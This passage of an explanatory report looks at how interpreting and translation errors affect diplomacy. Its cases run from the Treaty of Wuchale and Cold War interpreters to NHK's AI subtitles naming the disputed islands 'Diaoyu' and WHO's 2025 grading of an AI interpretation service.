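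Article 48 allows a state to withdraw its consent because of an error only if the error concerns a fact or situation that the state assumed to exist and that was an essential basis of its consent. A state cannot use the article if it contributed to the error or had reason to suspect one. An error that concerns only the wording leaves the treaty valid and is corrected under Article 79. The parties can initial a correction, exchange documents that set it out, or sign a corrected text of the whole treaty. The same rules apply when two language versions do not match. Unless the parties decide otherwise, the corrected text replaces the original from the start.

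Under Article 33, a version's authority does not depend on who wrote it. The Cambridge International Law Journal discusses an investment treaty between Mexico and Slovakia. Translators who had not been in the negotiating room produced its Slovak and Spanish versions, which have the same authority as the version the delegations negotiated. By the same logic, a version produced by software binds the governments that sign it as fully as one by a ministry's best translator.

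In practice, courts often prefer the clearer text, or the one in the language the judges know best, according to *Article 37*, an online commentary on the UN Watercourses Convention. That could put a small country at a disadvantage if few judges read its language.

### Article 17 under the present rules

The Convention does not govern a treaty of 1889, because Article 4 limits it to treaties concluded after it entered into force. But the International Court of Justice treats the rule on reconciling texts as customary law and has applied it to its own Statute of 1945, so it is fair to ask how the rule would apply to the 1889 treaty.

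Under Article 19 of the Treaty of Wuchale, the Italian and Amharic texts are both authentic and neither prevails. Comparing their verbs disproves the presumption that the two texts agree.

The next step is ordinary interpretation of both texts. Hansen-Lohrey (2025), in *Reconciling Divergent Meanings in the Interpretation of Multilingual Treaties*, proposes that the interpreter first look for a meaning that all the versions share. In a 1989 case, judges of the International Court had to reconcile the English "interests" with the Italian *diritti reali* ("real rights", meaning rights in property). They chose the narrower sense because the English word could include it. It is doubtful that *consente* can include "may" in the same way. The British writer G. F.-H. Berkeley thought in 1902 that the word allowed Menelik to believe he was not irrevocably bound, but Rubenson rejects this, and Giglio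 also reads it as an obligation.

When a treaty's wording is unclear, someone interpreting it may consider the negotiations and the circumstances of the signing. For Wuchale, nearly all the evidence favours the optional reading: the treaty of 1883, Menelik's refusal of an obligation and Antonelli's later assurance.

If the verbs still cannot be reconciled, the reading that best fits the treaty's object and purpose prevails, and that is not always the weaker verb. In the LaGrand case of 2001, the article on interim orders in the International Court's Statute had "ought" in English and *doivent*, "must", in French. The Court chose "must" because the purpose of the Statute was to let it do its work. Hansen-Lohrey cites the case as an example of reconciling texts by purpose, and it is the closest modern parallel to Article 17. Wuchale, however, was a treaty of friendship and trade between two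 sovereign states, which works perfectly well if one of them handles its own diplomatic correspondence. Italy could have objected that influence over Ethiopia was the whole point of the article, but Menelik never shared that purpose, and the International Law Commission, which drafted the Convention, speaks of "one common intention". The better answer is therefore that Article 17 gave him an option.

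An error claim under Article 48 would probably fail, since the mismatch lies in the wording and Menelik had made no mistake about the text he could read. Fraud, under Article 49, would be a stronger claim. If Antonelli deliberately deceived Menelik, Ethiopia could reject the whole treaty, or perhaps only Article 17. The historians' argument about Antonelli's intentions would change the legal result only for this claim. A state that goes along with a treaty after learning the facts loses the right to challenge it, but Menelik objected promptly.

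Legal historians have gone further. Rubenson concludes that the protectorate paragraph never had any validity, because the Amharic text had equal authority. But the Italian text had equal authority too, so his conclusion must also rest on the history of the negotiations. The legal scholar Hatem Elliesie regards the whole treaty as ineffective under general principles of international law, according to Sippel (2019), in *Völkerrechtliche Beziehungen zwischen Äthiopien und Italien im Lichte des Vertrages von Uccialli/Wuchale*, a review of Elliesie's book. The Vienna rules would more likely have preserved the treaty and settled the meaning of one verb.

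The last option is correction under Article 79. Menelik's first offer, in January 1891, was to keep the article as it stood in Amharic. This amounted to a correction, in which the two governments would have changed *consente* to an Italian phrase for "may" and initialled the change. But Article 79 works only if both sides agree that there is an error, and Italy did not. Without that agreement, the Convention requires a state that wants to leave a treaty to notify the other side, wait at least three months and seek a peaceful settlement. If a further year passes without a settlement, either side can start conciliation, but the conciliators' report is not binding.

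### Why these rules do not reach a conversation

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies only to written agreements. Article 3 preserves whatever legal force a spoken agreement between states has, but the Convention's rules on authentic texts do not extend to it. Those rules would be of little use anyway, because the words a minister hears through an earphone are unsigned and usually have no agreed record. There are therefore no texts to compare under Article 33 and no correction to initial under Article 79.

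A conversation can still be evidence of what a signed text means if somebody wrote it down. Antonelli's assurance to Menelik is evidence against Italy today because he recorded it in a memorandum. According to both NZHistory and Te Ara, the spoken discussion at Waitangi may have mattered more to the chiefs than the wording of either text. The Tribunal has to rely on what witnesses wrote down about it.

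An interpreter's mistake might also count as an error under Article 48 if it concerned a fact on which a state's consent to a treaty depended. The state would have to prove what the interpreter had said and that it had no reason to suspect a mistake. The second would be hard to prove if a bilingual adviser had been in the room and said nothing.

Most misheard sentences never reach a treaty. If the French delegation in the earlier example hears "We can accept inspections before March" and goes home to report a concession, neither side has signed anything, and no article of the Convention applies. Any claim against the software vendor would rest on contract and domestic law. In the talks, the error stands until someone who heard both languages speaks up or the delegations exchange written versions of what they said. Substituting "can" for "can't", like substituting *consente* for "may", changes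 how far a speaker is committed, and researchers tested machines on such words in 2026.

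## Errors by leaders' interpreters in 1956, 1977 and 1990

Treaties have no clause for correcting an interpreter's mistakes, so correction depends on the people in the room. In 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev's interpreter mistakenly conceded a disputed point, and Gorbachev withdrew the concession within seconds. In 1977 Polish officials heard President Jimmy Carter's interpreter make mistakes during a speech and let the interpreter finish. The best-known case, Nikita Khrushchev's "We will bury you" of 1956, was probably not an interpreting error.

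### Khrushchev and "We will bury you"

On 18 November 1956 Khrushchev spoke at a Moscow reception for the Polish leader Władysław Gomułka. Soviet troops had crushed the Hungarian uprising earlier that month, and Britain and France had attacked Egypt. According to Time's *We Will Bury You*, he told the Western diplomats that if they did not like the Soviet government, they need not accept its invitations. He added that, whether they liked it or not, "history is on our side. We will bury you!"

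"We will bury you" is a correct word-for-word translation of Khrushchev's *My vas pokhoronim*. Most accounts credit it to Viktor Sukhodrev, then at the start of a long career interpreting for Soviet leaders. Like the Russian verb, "bury" can describe what a murderer does with a victim or what a son does for his father. Khrushchev seems to have meant that communism would outlive capitalism. Marx and Engels had used a similar image when they wrote that the bourgeoisie produces its own gravediggers. Khrushchev's remark that history was on the Soviet side, which Western reporters also had, supports this reading.

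Ambassadors from twelve NATO countries walked out on Khrushchev during a different speech, the day before he said "We will bury you," so those words cannot have been the reason. The phrase caused him more trouble in 1959, when the mayor of Los Angeles, Norris Poulson, told him at a banquet that Americans would never let him bury their country. Khrushchev threw aside his prepared speech and replied furiously. Sukhodrev, who was interpreting, told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the worst part was the Ukrainian proverbs, because he did not speak Ukrainian.

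Khrushchev never apologised for the phrase, but he explained it several times. The State Department's *Despatch From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* records him saying that socialism was a higher form of society and bound to replace capitalism, and that he had never meant a physical burial. As proof, he said that his country had hired an American, Hugh Cooper, to help build a hydroelectric plant during the first Five Year Plan, and that Cooper's work was now child's play beside what Soviet engineers were doing. In Yugoslavia in 1963 he joked that nobody would need a shovel, because the West's own working class would do the burying.

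Temirbayev's (2025) master's thesis, *From Cold War Miscommunication to Modern Language Mediation*, blames the translator for not adapting the phrase and links the mistake to higher military spending. As with the *mokusatsu* story, this claim requires proof that the translation was wrong and that a better one would have changed events. The evidence for both is weak, since the rendering was faithful and it is hard to see what a milder one would have changed. This Day in Quotes' *We will bury you!* points out that "We shall outlive you" would have sounded just as threatening to most Americans in 1956, given the nuclear arms race. Washington also did not depend on the interpreter's English, because its ambassador in Moscow, Charles Bohlen, spoke fluent Russian. A prompt explanation from the Soviet foreign ministry would have helped more than a different translation.

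Interpreters sometimes soften a leader's words on purpose. When President Reagan welcomed Gorbachev to Washington in December 1987, he called the visit a coming together "not of allies — but of adversaries". His interpreter, Dimitry Zarechnak, had struggled with the word "adversaries", according to NPR's *The Pressures Of Being An Interpreter At A High-Stakes Summit*. The Russian *protivniki* sounds like the word for "disgusting", and Zarechnak thought it lacked the respect that English speakers can show an adversary. He said "competitors" instead, and Gorbachev gave a slight nod.

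The choice was deliberate, and Reagan's English was public, so any Russian speaker could compare the two. But Gorbachev still heard a gentler sentence than Reagan had spoken. In a closed meeting, the same choice could have misled him about the president's attitude, and no one could have shown it afterwards. As Kendall notes in her review, *To Put It Diplomatically…*, the translator Anna Aslanyan opens her book *Dancing on Ropes* by asking whether interpreters should let their choice of words influence events.

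### Carter's arrival in Warsaw

Carter landed in Warsaw late on 29 December 1977, on the first stop of a nine-day tour. His interpreter into Polish was Steven Seymour, a New York freelancer whom the State Department had hired at $150 a day. By the next day, reporters were saying that Seymour had mangled the president's greeting. The table below compares the English text in the American Presidency Project's *Warsaw, Poland Remarks of the President and First Secretary Edward Gierek* (1977) with the versions in Time's *Winging His Way into '78* and NPR's *Trump's Recently Disclosed Putin Conversation Is 'Nixon All Over Again'* (2017).

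| What Carter said | What the Polish audience heard, according to the press |
|---|---|
| "When I left the United States this morning" | He had abandoned the United States |
| He had come "to understand your desires for the future" | A word for sexual desire |
| "Pulaski County, Georgia" | "Pulaski Duchy" |
| Praise for the Polish constitution of 3 May 1791 | Ridicule of the constitution |

An even cruder version, in which Carter was happy to grasp Poland's private parts, also spread worldwide. CelebHub's *Jimmy Carter's 1977 New Year's Trip to Poland Ended in Disaster* (2025), a repost of a People magazine article, acknowledges that Polish journalists may have exaggerated it.

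The right-hand column is less reliable than it looks, because for 45 years hardly anyone who wrote about the speech had checked what Seymour said. Chekin (2023) was the first researcher to work from the White House recording of the ceremony, and he transcribed Seymour's Polish in full. American reporters, who knew no Polish, had picked up the mistakes from hearsay, and later Polish writers translated them back from English reports. The Warsaw newspapers had printed an official translation that did not use Seymour's words.

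Chekin finds errors and inaccuracies in the recording but considers much of the press criticism unfair and attributes it to politics. Carter's complaint in his diary was less sensational than the newspapers' complaints. He wrote that the interpreter used "outmoded Polish words and phrases" and something like Russian syntax. Time also reported a few Russian words among the Polish. Russian was one of Seymour's working languages, and Polish was perhaps his fourth, as a presenter recalled on NPR Illinois (2017).

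Seymour had very little chance to prepare. *Word to the wise* (Wilson, 1978) gives the account of Cyril Muromcew, the State Department linguist who went with him. The two men could not get even an outline of the speech in Washington, and the embassy in Warsaw had none. They then stood for two hours in freezing rain waiting for the plane. Seymour finally received the text as the ceremony began and studied it while a Polish linguist read the English version of the welcome by Edward Gierek, the Polish party leader. Ten minutes later he was at the podium. Muromcew thought Seymour's syntax was awkward at times and some of his words were unfortunate, but that the performance was "not half as bad" as the press made out.

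About 300 Polish officials could have noticed the errors at once. Time describes them as alternately annoyed and amused, but no account mentions anyone interrupting. The Polish linguist was also there, and Carter was travelling with his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who spoke Polish. One of them might have spoken up at a negotiating table, but a welcoming ceremony has no pause for corrections, and a correction in front of the cameras would have embarrassed both governments. Carter wrote that his side discovered the problem later.

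By the second day, the State Department had Seymour interpreting only from Polish into English and a Polish translator, Jerzy Krycki, interpreting Carter's speech. When Carter began to speak at a press conference, Krycki stayed silent. He later admitted that he could not follow Carter's Southern accent and had thought silence better than a wrong translation. Everyone could tell that something had gone wrong, whereas nobody on the American side had known about the errors the night before.

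Seymour said he learned of the complaints only on New Year's Eve, from an American journalist. He did not apologise. He told the New York Times that he was proud of his work, and he blamed the weather and the lack of a text. "My face was cold, my hands were numb, and I was soaked," he said. Gierek told American reporters that no Pole would say a bad word about an interpreter, "even when we have to grit our teeth". Carter sent Seymour a handwritten note saying that people who had analysed the translation considered the errors minor. After Seymour's death in 2014, colleagues found a letter from Carter among his papers, perhaps the same note, telling him not to let "the exaggerated criticisms" disturb him.

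The errors did not harm policy. The day after the speech, Carter and Gierek talked for three hours and 45 minutes, after which Carter announced $200 million in credits for Polish purchases of food and grain. An American diplomat who was in Warsaw at the time recalls in AFSA's *Prying Open Closed Society Poland* that the talks improved understanding between the governments. A Polish linguist with an hour and the English text would have caught most of Seymour's mistakes before he spoke.

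### Korchilov's "verifying"

Igor Korchilov interpreted for Gorbachev from 1987 to 1990, and his own account is the main source for his mistake. In 1990 Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush were in the White House Cabinet Room discussing Open Skies, a proposal to let each side fly over the other's territory to check that it was keeping to arms control agreements. The Americans wanted the country making the inspection, the "verifying" party, to supply the aircraft, while the Soviet side wanted the country under inspection, the "verified" party, to supply them.

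Gorbachev restated the Soviet position that the verified party should provide the aircraft. Korchilov mistakenly said in English that the aircraft would be "made available by the verifying party", which was the American position, so Gorbachev seemed to have conceded the point.

Everyone froze and turned to look at him. Gorbachev said, "No, no — I never said that." He relied on interpreters for English, so the sudden silence may have alerted him. The Americans had reason to be startled, because they knew the Soviet position and had just heard the opposite. If the two sides had been discussing something new, "verifying" would have sounded plausible.

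Korchilov wrote in his memoir that he had wished the earth would swallow him up. He later apologised to Bush, who looked stern and then told him, "Relax, the good news is that you didn't start World War III." He also apologised to Gorbachev, who replied, "Only those who do nothing make no mistakes." Decades later, Korchilov told NPR that he was still extremely embarrassed.

The mistake did not affect the talks because it was corrected before anyone could act on it, but the point mattered to both governments. Under the Open Skies treaty that the United States, Russia and other states signed in 1992, after the Soviet Union broke up, the inspecting country may bring its own aircraft, but the country under inspection may insist on supplying one instead.

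### How interpreters answer for their mistakes

Korchilov could apologise because everyone in the room knew the mistake was his. Identifying who made an error is the simplest part of human accountability, but it is easy to abuse. Newspapers could name Seymour, so he took the blame for a late text and for the State Department's decision to have him interpret into Polish. Chekin observes that the public hardly notices interpreters until something goes badly wrong.

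The second interpreter is a stronger safeguard, but leaders have often gone without one. Zarechnak told NPR that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger "simply never used our interpreters", a practice he called atrocious. Harry Obst, another former White House interpreter, said the two men did not want their own secretary of state to know what they were discussing. Leaders who want secrecy may see a second interpreter mainly as another witness. George Shultz, as secretary of state, once chose to use only the Russian interpreter, and his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, once asked for only the American one. President Trump spoke to President Putin at a G20 summit in 2017 with no American interpreter present.

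The risk is greater when the only interpreter also writes the record. A former interpreter for Gorbachev told Meduza's *Like the failed summit before the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2018) that interpreters or aides transcribed one-on-one talks. He worked from a notepad and memory, and as far as he knew nobody used a tape recorder. If he had misheard a word, the error would probably have gone into the minutes. An agreed written statement avoids this, because both governments' linguists can compare the versions before anyone relies on them. Pavel Palazhchenko, who also interpreted for Gorbachev, argues for putting summit deals in writing in WHYY's *Gorbachev's interpreter*.

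Speed matters because a correction helps only if it reaches the people who heard the mistake. Gorbachev's correction reached them in the same room, before the next sentence. Khrushchev's explanations went to visitors and audiences in other countries, years after newspapers had printed the phrase.

Reputation is supposed to keep interpreters careful, but it punishes errors unevenly. Seymour became an international joke, yet his employer seems to have kept its confidence in him. Seven weeks after Warsaw, he was interpreting Russian at Soviet–American talks in Geneva, according to Burlington Saturday Times News' *Interpreter Still On Job* (1978). The State Department would not disclose their subject because the assignment was classified. This was a sensible outcome because it returned him to a language he knew better.

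Leaders can also scold an interpreter who has translated correctly. MercoPress' *Lula troubled by interpreter's poor work at G20 Summit* (2025) reports that Brazil's President Lula broke off at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 to tell his interpreter to speak up, saying "You're translating only for yourself". He did not complain that the translation was wrong.

Professional codes set out interpreters' duties to the people they work for. The International Association of Conference Interpreters has long required its members to keep secret everything they hear at private meetings, to turn down work for which they are not qualified, and to ask for speeches in advance. A model code for American court interpreters adds a duty to correct any error the interpreter discovers during the proceedings, which fits Korchilov's case. Codes have limits, since an interpreter can ask for a text,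 as Seymour and Muromcew did, but cannot make the White House supply one.

Interpreters also differ about what faithfulness requires. In *The Interpreter*, an article about the United Nations' conference interpreters, one of them insists on being "absolutely faithful" to what a delegate is trying to convey, but also describes clearing up muddy passages and adding a few words of explanation. A delegate who was being vague on purpose might not want that clarification.

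Korchilov was a veteran interpreter and still said "verifying" by mistake. Others in the Cabinet Room caught the error because they knew the subject and were free to interrupt. A government that uses software can still have knowledgeable people present and let them interrupt, for example by having a bilingual official monitor the output live.

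## NHK's AI subtitles and the disputed islands, 2025

On 10 February 2025 an employee of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, noticed that the Chinese subtitles on its English news stream used the Chinese name for a group of disputed islands. Japan controls the islands and calls them the Senkaku, while China claims them and calls them the Diaoyu. Software had produced the subtitles, and NHK shut down the service in all nine languages the same day. This happened in news coverage of a summit, but the choice of name can cause the same trouble in a negotiation.

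### From English speech to Chinese subtitles

NHK's international channel streams English programmes 24 hours a day. In April 2020 NHK began offering automatic subtitles in six languages, and later added more. According to *NHK WORLD-JAPAN introduces Ukrainian subtitles* (2022), a notice from the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union (ABU), viewers could by then choose simplified or traditional Chinese, French, Indonesian, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish, Thai or Vietnamese. NHK added Ukrainian on 2 March 2022, within a week of Russia's full-scale invasion.

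NHK produced the subtitles with a cascade that left out the synthetic voice. It turned the English speech into English subtitles, Google's translation function converted those into the other languages, and viewers saw them in real time. The Jiji news agency described this process in a report that appears in *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025), part of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures.

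The error appeared in a 4 p.m. news item about China's reaction to a meeting between Japan's prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, and President Trump. The Chinese subtitles read, in English translation, "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" and "Japan controls the Diaoyu Islands", according to the Yomiuri newspaper's report in AI Incident Database's *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025).

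The news reports did not include the English line behind these subtitles, but it almost certainly used the Japanese name. Two days later, in NHK World's *English News at 14:00 (JST), February 12* (2025), the newsreader said "Okinawa Prefecture's Senkaku Islands", which matches the first subtitle except for the name. Google's program therefore probably changed the name, and NHK also attributed the change to it.

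The likely cause is the text that translation programs learn from. Most Chinese writers call the islands Diaoyu, so a program that learns from typical usage will translate the English "Senkaku" as "Diaoyu". Chinese also has a form of the Japanese name (尖阁诸岛), but few writers outside Japan use it.

Later accounts of the case also contain errors. The English headline in AI Incident Database's *NHK to end multilingual subtitle service* (2025), which comes from a Japanese news report, places the error in the English subtitles, but the article correctly places it in the Chinese ones.

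### Why the name mattered

The islands are uninhabited and cover about seven square kilometres of the East China Sea. Japan administers them as part of Okinawa Prefecture, and both China and Taiwan claim them. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Yoshimasa Hayashi, described them as "inherent territory based on history and international law" (The Atlas News, 2024). On 7 July 2026 Japanese and Chinese coast guard ships faced off nearby, and each side claimed to have driven the other out, according to CNA's *Japan, China coast guards face off near disputed islands* (2026). Later that month Beijing released a documentary series on the islands, part of a longer effort to convince other countries that the islands belong to China, according to Wang's *Beijing fires new salvo at Tokyo with documentary on disputed Diaoyu Islands* (2026).

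Many publishers would not have considered "Diaoyu" an error. Ryall's *Japan's broadcaster NHK slammed*, in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, uses the Chinese name in its headline and adds the Japanese name in a photo caption. CNA, a Singapore broadcaster, gives both names. NHK has less freedom because its standards for international news require it to convey the Japanese government's official views accurately, according to Jiji Press' *NHK Faces Administrative Guidance over Chinese Staffer's Remarks*.

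The subtitles were also inconsistent, since they gave the islands a Chinese name but placed them in a Japanese prefecture. A bilingual examiner checking only whether the subtitles referred to the right place would have passed them. But they misrepresented the speaker, because someone who says "Senkaku" accepts Japan's usage, while someone who says "Diaoyu" usually accepts China's.

This kind of error could do damage in a negotiation. If a Japanese minister said "Senkaku" and the Chinese delegation heard "Diaoyu", the minister would seem to have adopted China's name for the islands under discussion. A competent diplomatic interpreter keeps the name the speaker used. A minister who knows no Chinese could not notice the change, and the Chinese delegates might either think nothing of hearing their usual name or note it down.

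### Who answered for it

Six months earlier, NHK had a far more serious breach over the same islands. On 19 August 2024, a Chinese newscaster on its radio service went off script for about 20 seconds and said live on air that the islands were Chinese territory. NHK's president, Nobuo Inaba, apologised to the ruling party (The Japan Times, 2024). *Japan NHK Executive Team Returns Salaries After Broadcast Error* (The Asia Business Daily) lists the penalties inside NHK. In September the communications ministry issued a warning, *NHK's Problems Related to International Radio Broadcasting, etc* (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2024). A Tokyo court later ordered the newscaster to pay NHK damages, according to The Japan Times, in a ruling that East View Press dates to 1 September 2025.

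| | Newscaster, August 2024 | AI subtitles, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What went out | A claim that the islands were Chinese territory | The Chinese name for the islands |
| Consequences for whoever produced the words | Lost his contract and had to pay ¥11 million | No person produced them |
| Consequences for managers | One director resigned, four executives gave back half a month's pay, and five others faced discipline | None reported |
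| Government response | Formal warning | None reported |
| What NHK changed | Aired recorded news in place of live bulletins | Ended the subtitles |

The difference is partly fair, since the newscaster deliberately made a political statement, while the subtitles contained a wrong name. NHK also responded quickly to the subtitle error, announcing it on 12 February, and Inaba told reporters that "unstable translations" had made the service inappropriate for NHK. But NHK's published explanation covered only Google's software. After the newscaster's outburst, NHK investigated its own management and disciplined those in charge. It could have asked similar questions about the subtitles, such as who had approved automatic Chinese text without a rule for the country's most sensitive place names.

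Most of the responsibility was NHK's, because it knew its own standards, chose the software and published the output with nobody reading it first. Google supplied general-purpose software in which "Diaoyu" is the normal Chinese name for the islands, and had no part in choosing the programme or its audience. How much a vendor owes its customer depends largely on its terms, which a later section covers. The AI Incident Database makes a similar division, listing Google as the alleged developer and NHK as the deployer, though it also lists NHK among those harmed.

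That list of the harmed includes Japan–China relations, but the news reports contain no evidence of harm to them. Another catalogue entry, the OECD's *NHK Halts AI-Driven Multilingual Subtitles Over Translation Error*, which an AI system wrote, refers to regulatory intervention. The Japanese news reports describe no such intervention. According to them, NHK itself decided to end the service.

### What the on-screen warning achieved

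Viewers of the subtitles saw two notices, one that the translation was automatic and one that it "may not be complete". The notices were honest and useful in one respect, because they gave a Chinese viewer surprised by the name a reason to suspect the software before concluding that Japan's public broadcaster had changed its position.

Warnings that a translation might be incomplete did not help viewers find the error, because no words were missing. The name would also have looked normal to most readers of Chinese. To catch the mistake, a viewer had to listen to the English, read the Chinese at the same time and know NHK's rule about names. Few people outside NHK could do all three, and viewers who needed the subtitles because they knew no English could not.

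Labels of this kind are also easy to overlook once people are used to them, especially when the translation is fluent. In 2017 Facebook's automatic translation turned a Palestinian builder's "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. Israeli police arrested him and questioned him for several hours. By contemporary accounts, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the original, which would have cleared him. The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026) retells the case.

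NHK did not use its warning as a defence. Inaba treated the text on the screen as NHK's own instead of arguing that viewers knew the risk. This was the better view, because a warning can tell viewers about a risk without enabling them to manage it.

NHK's own staff were much better placed to catch the error. After the discovery they reviewed the previous week and, according to the report with the mistaken headline, had already confirmed similar errors in the past four days, though it is unclear whether errors occurred on each day. The Chinese name had appeared before and nobody had acted on it, which suggests that NHK did not routinely check the Chinese text. The review also shows that staff had some record of past subtitles to search. A daily search for the Chinese name would have been easy, and it would probably have found the error before the bulletin on 10 February.

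### A glossary or no service at all

A machine translation glossary lists terms and the rendering the program must use for each. Google offers glossaries in the advanced version of its paid translation service, but the news reports do not mention whether NHK used one. A single entry pairing "Senkaku Islands" with the Japanese name in Chinese characters would have prevented both subtitles the employee saw. Human interpreters have long prepared such lists before meetings, and The Professional Interpreter accepts AI help in preparing them, though it criticizes the use of AI in the booth.

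There are several ways in which a glossary can still fail:

- Speech recognition may misspell the name in the English subtitles, so that the program finds no match. WHO's 2025 test of an AI interpretation service, covered in the next section, also turned up misread names.
- Somebody has to think of the name beforehand. NHK also offered Korean subtitles, and Japan and South Korea both claim the islets that Japan calls Takeshima and Korea calls Dokdo, so the Korean version probably carried the same risk.
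- A list fixes terms and leaves the rest of the sentence to the program. If the software turned "Japan controls" into "Japan occupies", every name could be correct and the sentence would still take China's side.

A filter, which blocks certain words in the output, is a cruder tool than a glossary. In April 2026, South Korea's public broadcaster KBS apologised and promised stronger filtering after its live AI subtitles for the launch of NASA's Artemis II mission turned technical terms into Korean swear words, according to the OECD's *KBS AI Subtitle Error Broadcasts Profanity During Artemis II Launch* (2026). Filtering suits profanity, which a news broadcaster never wants on screen, but it suits "Diaoyu" less well because NHK sometimes has to report what China calls the islands. A glossary can handle this with a separate entry for each name.

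Ending the service removed every risk of this kind, but viewers who relied on Ukrainian or Vietnamese subtitles lost them because of a name in the Chinese ones. NHK kept other multilingual services, and by April 2025 it had expanded its emergency alerts to 11 languages, according to ContentAsia's *NHK doubles emergency alerts capability* (2025).

NHK acted sensibly in switching the subtitles off on 10 February, because it did not know what else was wrong and had received the ministry's warning only five months before. Keeping them off is harder to justify on the published facts, because NHK could have restored the less sensitive languages first, each with a glossary and a daily search of the output.

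Inaba said the remedy was for NHK to urgently develop its own translation system. NHK's engineers were already capable of such work. *NHK Submission to WAT 2025* (Mino, Endo and Kawai, 2025) describes training a language model to translate whole Japanese news articles into English as professional translators would. Live subtitling into Chinese is a different task, and a model trained on ordinary Chinese text would learn the same name for the islands unless NHK corrected it. The main gain would be in accountability, since NHK would be both vendor and deployer.

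NHK had also considered AI voices after the newscaster's outburst, to guard against presenters who depart from the script. A synthetic voice that reads text an editor has approved is much less risky than the subtitle software, which produced wording no editor had seen.

A glossary is easier to use at a summit than on a 24-hour news channel, because the agenda is known, the list of disputed names is short, and each delegation can check the entries in its own language beforehand. The two sides do not have to agree on a name, as long as they agree that the software will keep the one the speaker used.

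### No known AI error between leaders

As of early December 2026, no AI interpretation error in a negotiation between national leaders appears to have been publicly documented. Such a case would have been an obvious choice for The Professional Interpreter's October 2026 collection of the worst incidents, but the collection's diplomatic example is the NHK subtitles.

The simplest explanation for the absence of errors is that leaders seldom use AI interpretation with each other. Canada staffed the 2025 G7 summit with human interpreters, and even Steve Witkoff relied on the Kremlin's interpreters. If software has interpreted no such meetings, we can't judge its accuracy from the absence of errors.

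Even a modest number of uses without a serious error would be weak evidence of reliability. As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent trials all succeed, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. After thirty leaders' meetings without a serious error, the rate could therefore still be about one in ten. This calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed and reported any error, which is doubtful for closed meetings.

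The errors of human interpreters became known for reasons that may not apply to software. Korchilov wrote about his in a memoir, and Seymour made his in front of reporters. The NHK error appeared on a public stream, and an employee happened to be reading the Chinese subtitles. A private conversation between two leaders may not be recorded, and both governments may prefer to keep a misunderstanding quiet. Software may also be used without anyone's knowledge. Colleagues in other booths caught the interpreters who were secretly reading out AI translations, but a meeting with only one interpreter would have no colleagues to notice.

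## WHO's 2025 test of an AI interpretation service

No AI interpretation error between national leaders is on the public record, so the best evidence on how software handles diplomatic speech comes from tests. In 2025, the World Health Organization (WHO) reported on a test that used real speeches by government delegates. Its interpretation team ran 18 speeches through Wordly, a commercial AI interpretation service, and graded the 90 resulting interpretations. Only one reached the pass mark, and the graders found that every interpretation contained at least one error that could have embarrassed WHO, the speaker or a member state.

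### What the team tested

According to WHO's *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation*, the organisation's technical units had asked the interpreters whether AI could keep meetings multilingual when funds were short. The team had already reviewed a few meetings that used AI interpretation and judged the quality too low. It then began a fuller study limited to quality and reputational risk, leaving cost, confidentiality, security and legal accountability for later.

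The team looked for a service that handled every step from speech to synthetic voice in WHO's six official languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. It set aside Interprefy, which the World Trade Organization had recently assessed. That left two companies, and only Wordly replied. Nimdzi, a consultancy that was reviewing WHO's language services, considered Wordly the top provider.

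All the speeches came from the May 2024 session of the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states. The team picked three in each of six languages, looking for difficulties such as accents, figures, acronyms, proper names and cultural references. WHO considers 100 to 115 words a minute ideal for interpreting, and it classed half of the 18 speeches as very fast. The speeches averaged less than three minutes and totalled about 50 minutes. Wordly interpreted each one into the other five languages, producing 90 interpretations. For 12 speeches, the team told the software which language to expect. The other six, one in each language, formed a multilingual series in which the software had to detect the language.

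### How the grading worked

Wordly's transcript divides a speech into segments of one or two sentences. A grader gave each segment 1 if the interpretation was good, 0.5 if it was poor and 0 if it was unacceptable. The score was the average grade, and the pass mark was 75%. Grammar and delivery counted only where they affected the meaning.

Graders also listed the reputational risks in each interpretation. WHO defined these as anything that could make the speaker look ridiculous, disrupt the meeting, have political or diplomatic consequences, or threaten the values, image or identity of WHO, the speaker or the speaker's country. One such risk disqualified an interpretation, whatever its score.

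The following invented speech by a Greek minister shows how the two rules work together. The errors resemble ones that the graders found.

| Segment | What the minister says | What delegates hear, put back into English | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Thank you, Chair." | "Thank you, Chair." | 1 |
| 2 | "Greece welcomes this report." | "Chris welcomes this report." | 0.5, with a reputational risk |
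| 3 | "We have opened 40 clinics." | "We have opened 40 clinics." | 1 |
| 4 | "They serve remote islands." | "They serve remote islands." | 1 |
| 5 | "We have trained nurses, midwives and paramedics." | "We have trained nurses and midwives." | 0.5 |
| 6 | "Maternal deaths fell by about 70%." | "Maternal deaths fell to about 70%." | 0 |
| 7–10 | Four sentences about funding | The same four sentences | 1 each |

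The grades add up to 8 out of 10, or 80%, which is above the pass mark. But "Chris" makes the minister look ridiculous, so the interpretation fails. If the software had said "Greece", the interpretation would have scored 85% and passed, although delegates would still have heard a false figure for maternal deaths. A stricter grader might have counted that figure as a reputational risk too.

Every segment has the same weight, so a false death rate lowers the score no more than a garbled "Thank you, Chair". The speeches were short, and most probably had 10 to 20 segments, so one unacceptable segment would have lowered the score by 5 to 10 percentage points. Different performances can also get the same score. An interpretation gets 50% if every segment is poor, or if half are good and half are unacceptable.

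Some scores are less certain for two reasons. When no grader knew both languages, graders worked from an English translation of the speech. For the Chinese speech in the multilingual series, graders who knew no Chinese judged only whether the output made sense. They could not detect a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning, so those five scores may be too high.

### Reputational risk as a criterion

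The main weakness of an average is that one serious error hardly changes it, and the rule on reputational risks makes up for this. Korchilov's "verifying" reversed the Soviet position, but it was one wrong word in a long meeting, so any percentage score for his work that day would have been excellent.

Research on interpreting supports judging errors by their effect. Downie and Moorkens (2026), in *What do the metrics mean?*, note that automatic scoring programs measure how closely an interpretation matches the source and ignore the purpose of the event. They find that researchers disagree on how to measure interpreting quality but increasingly agree that any measure must take context into account.

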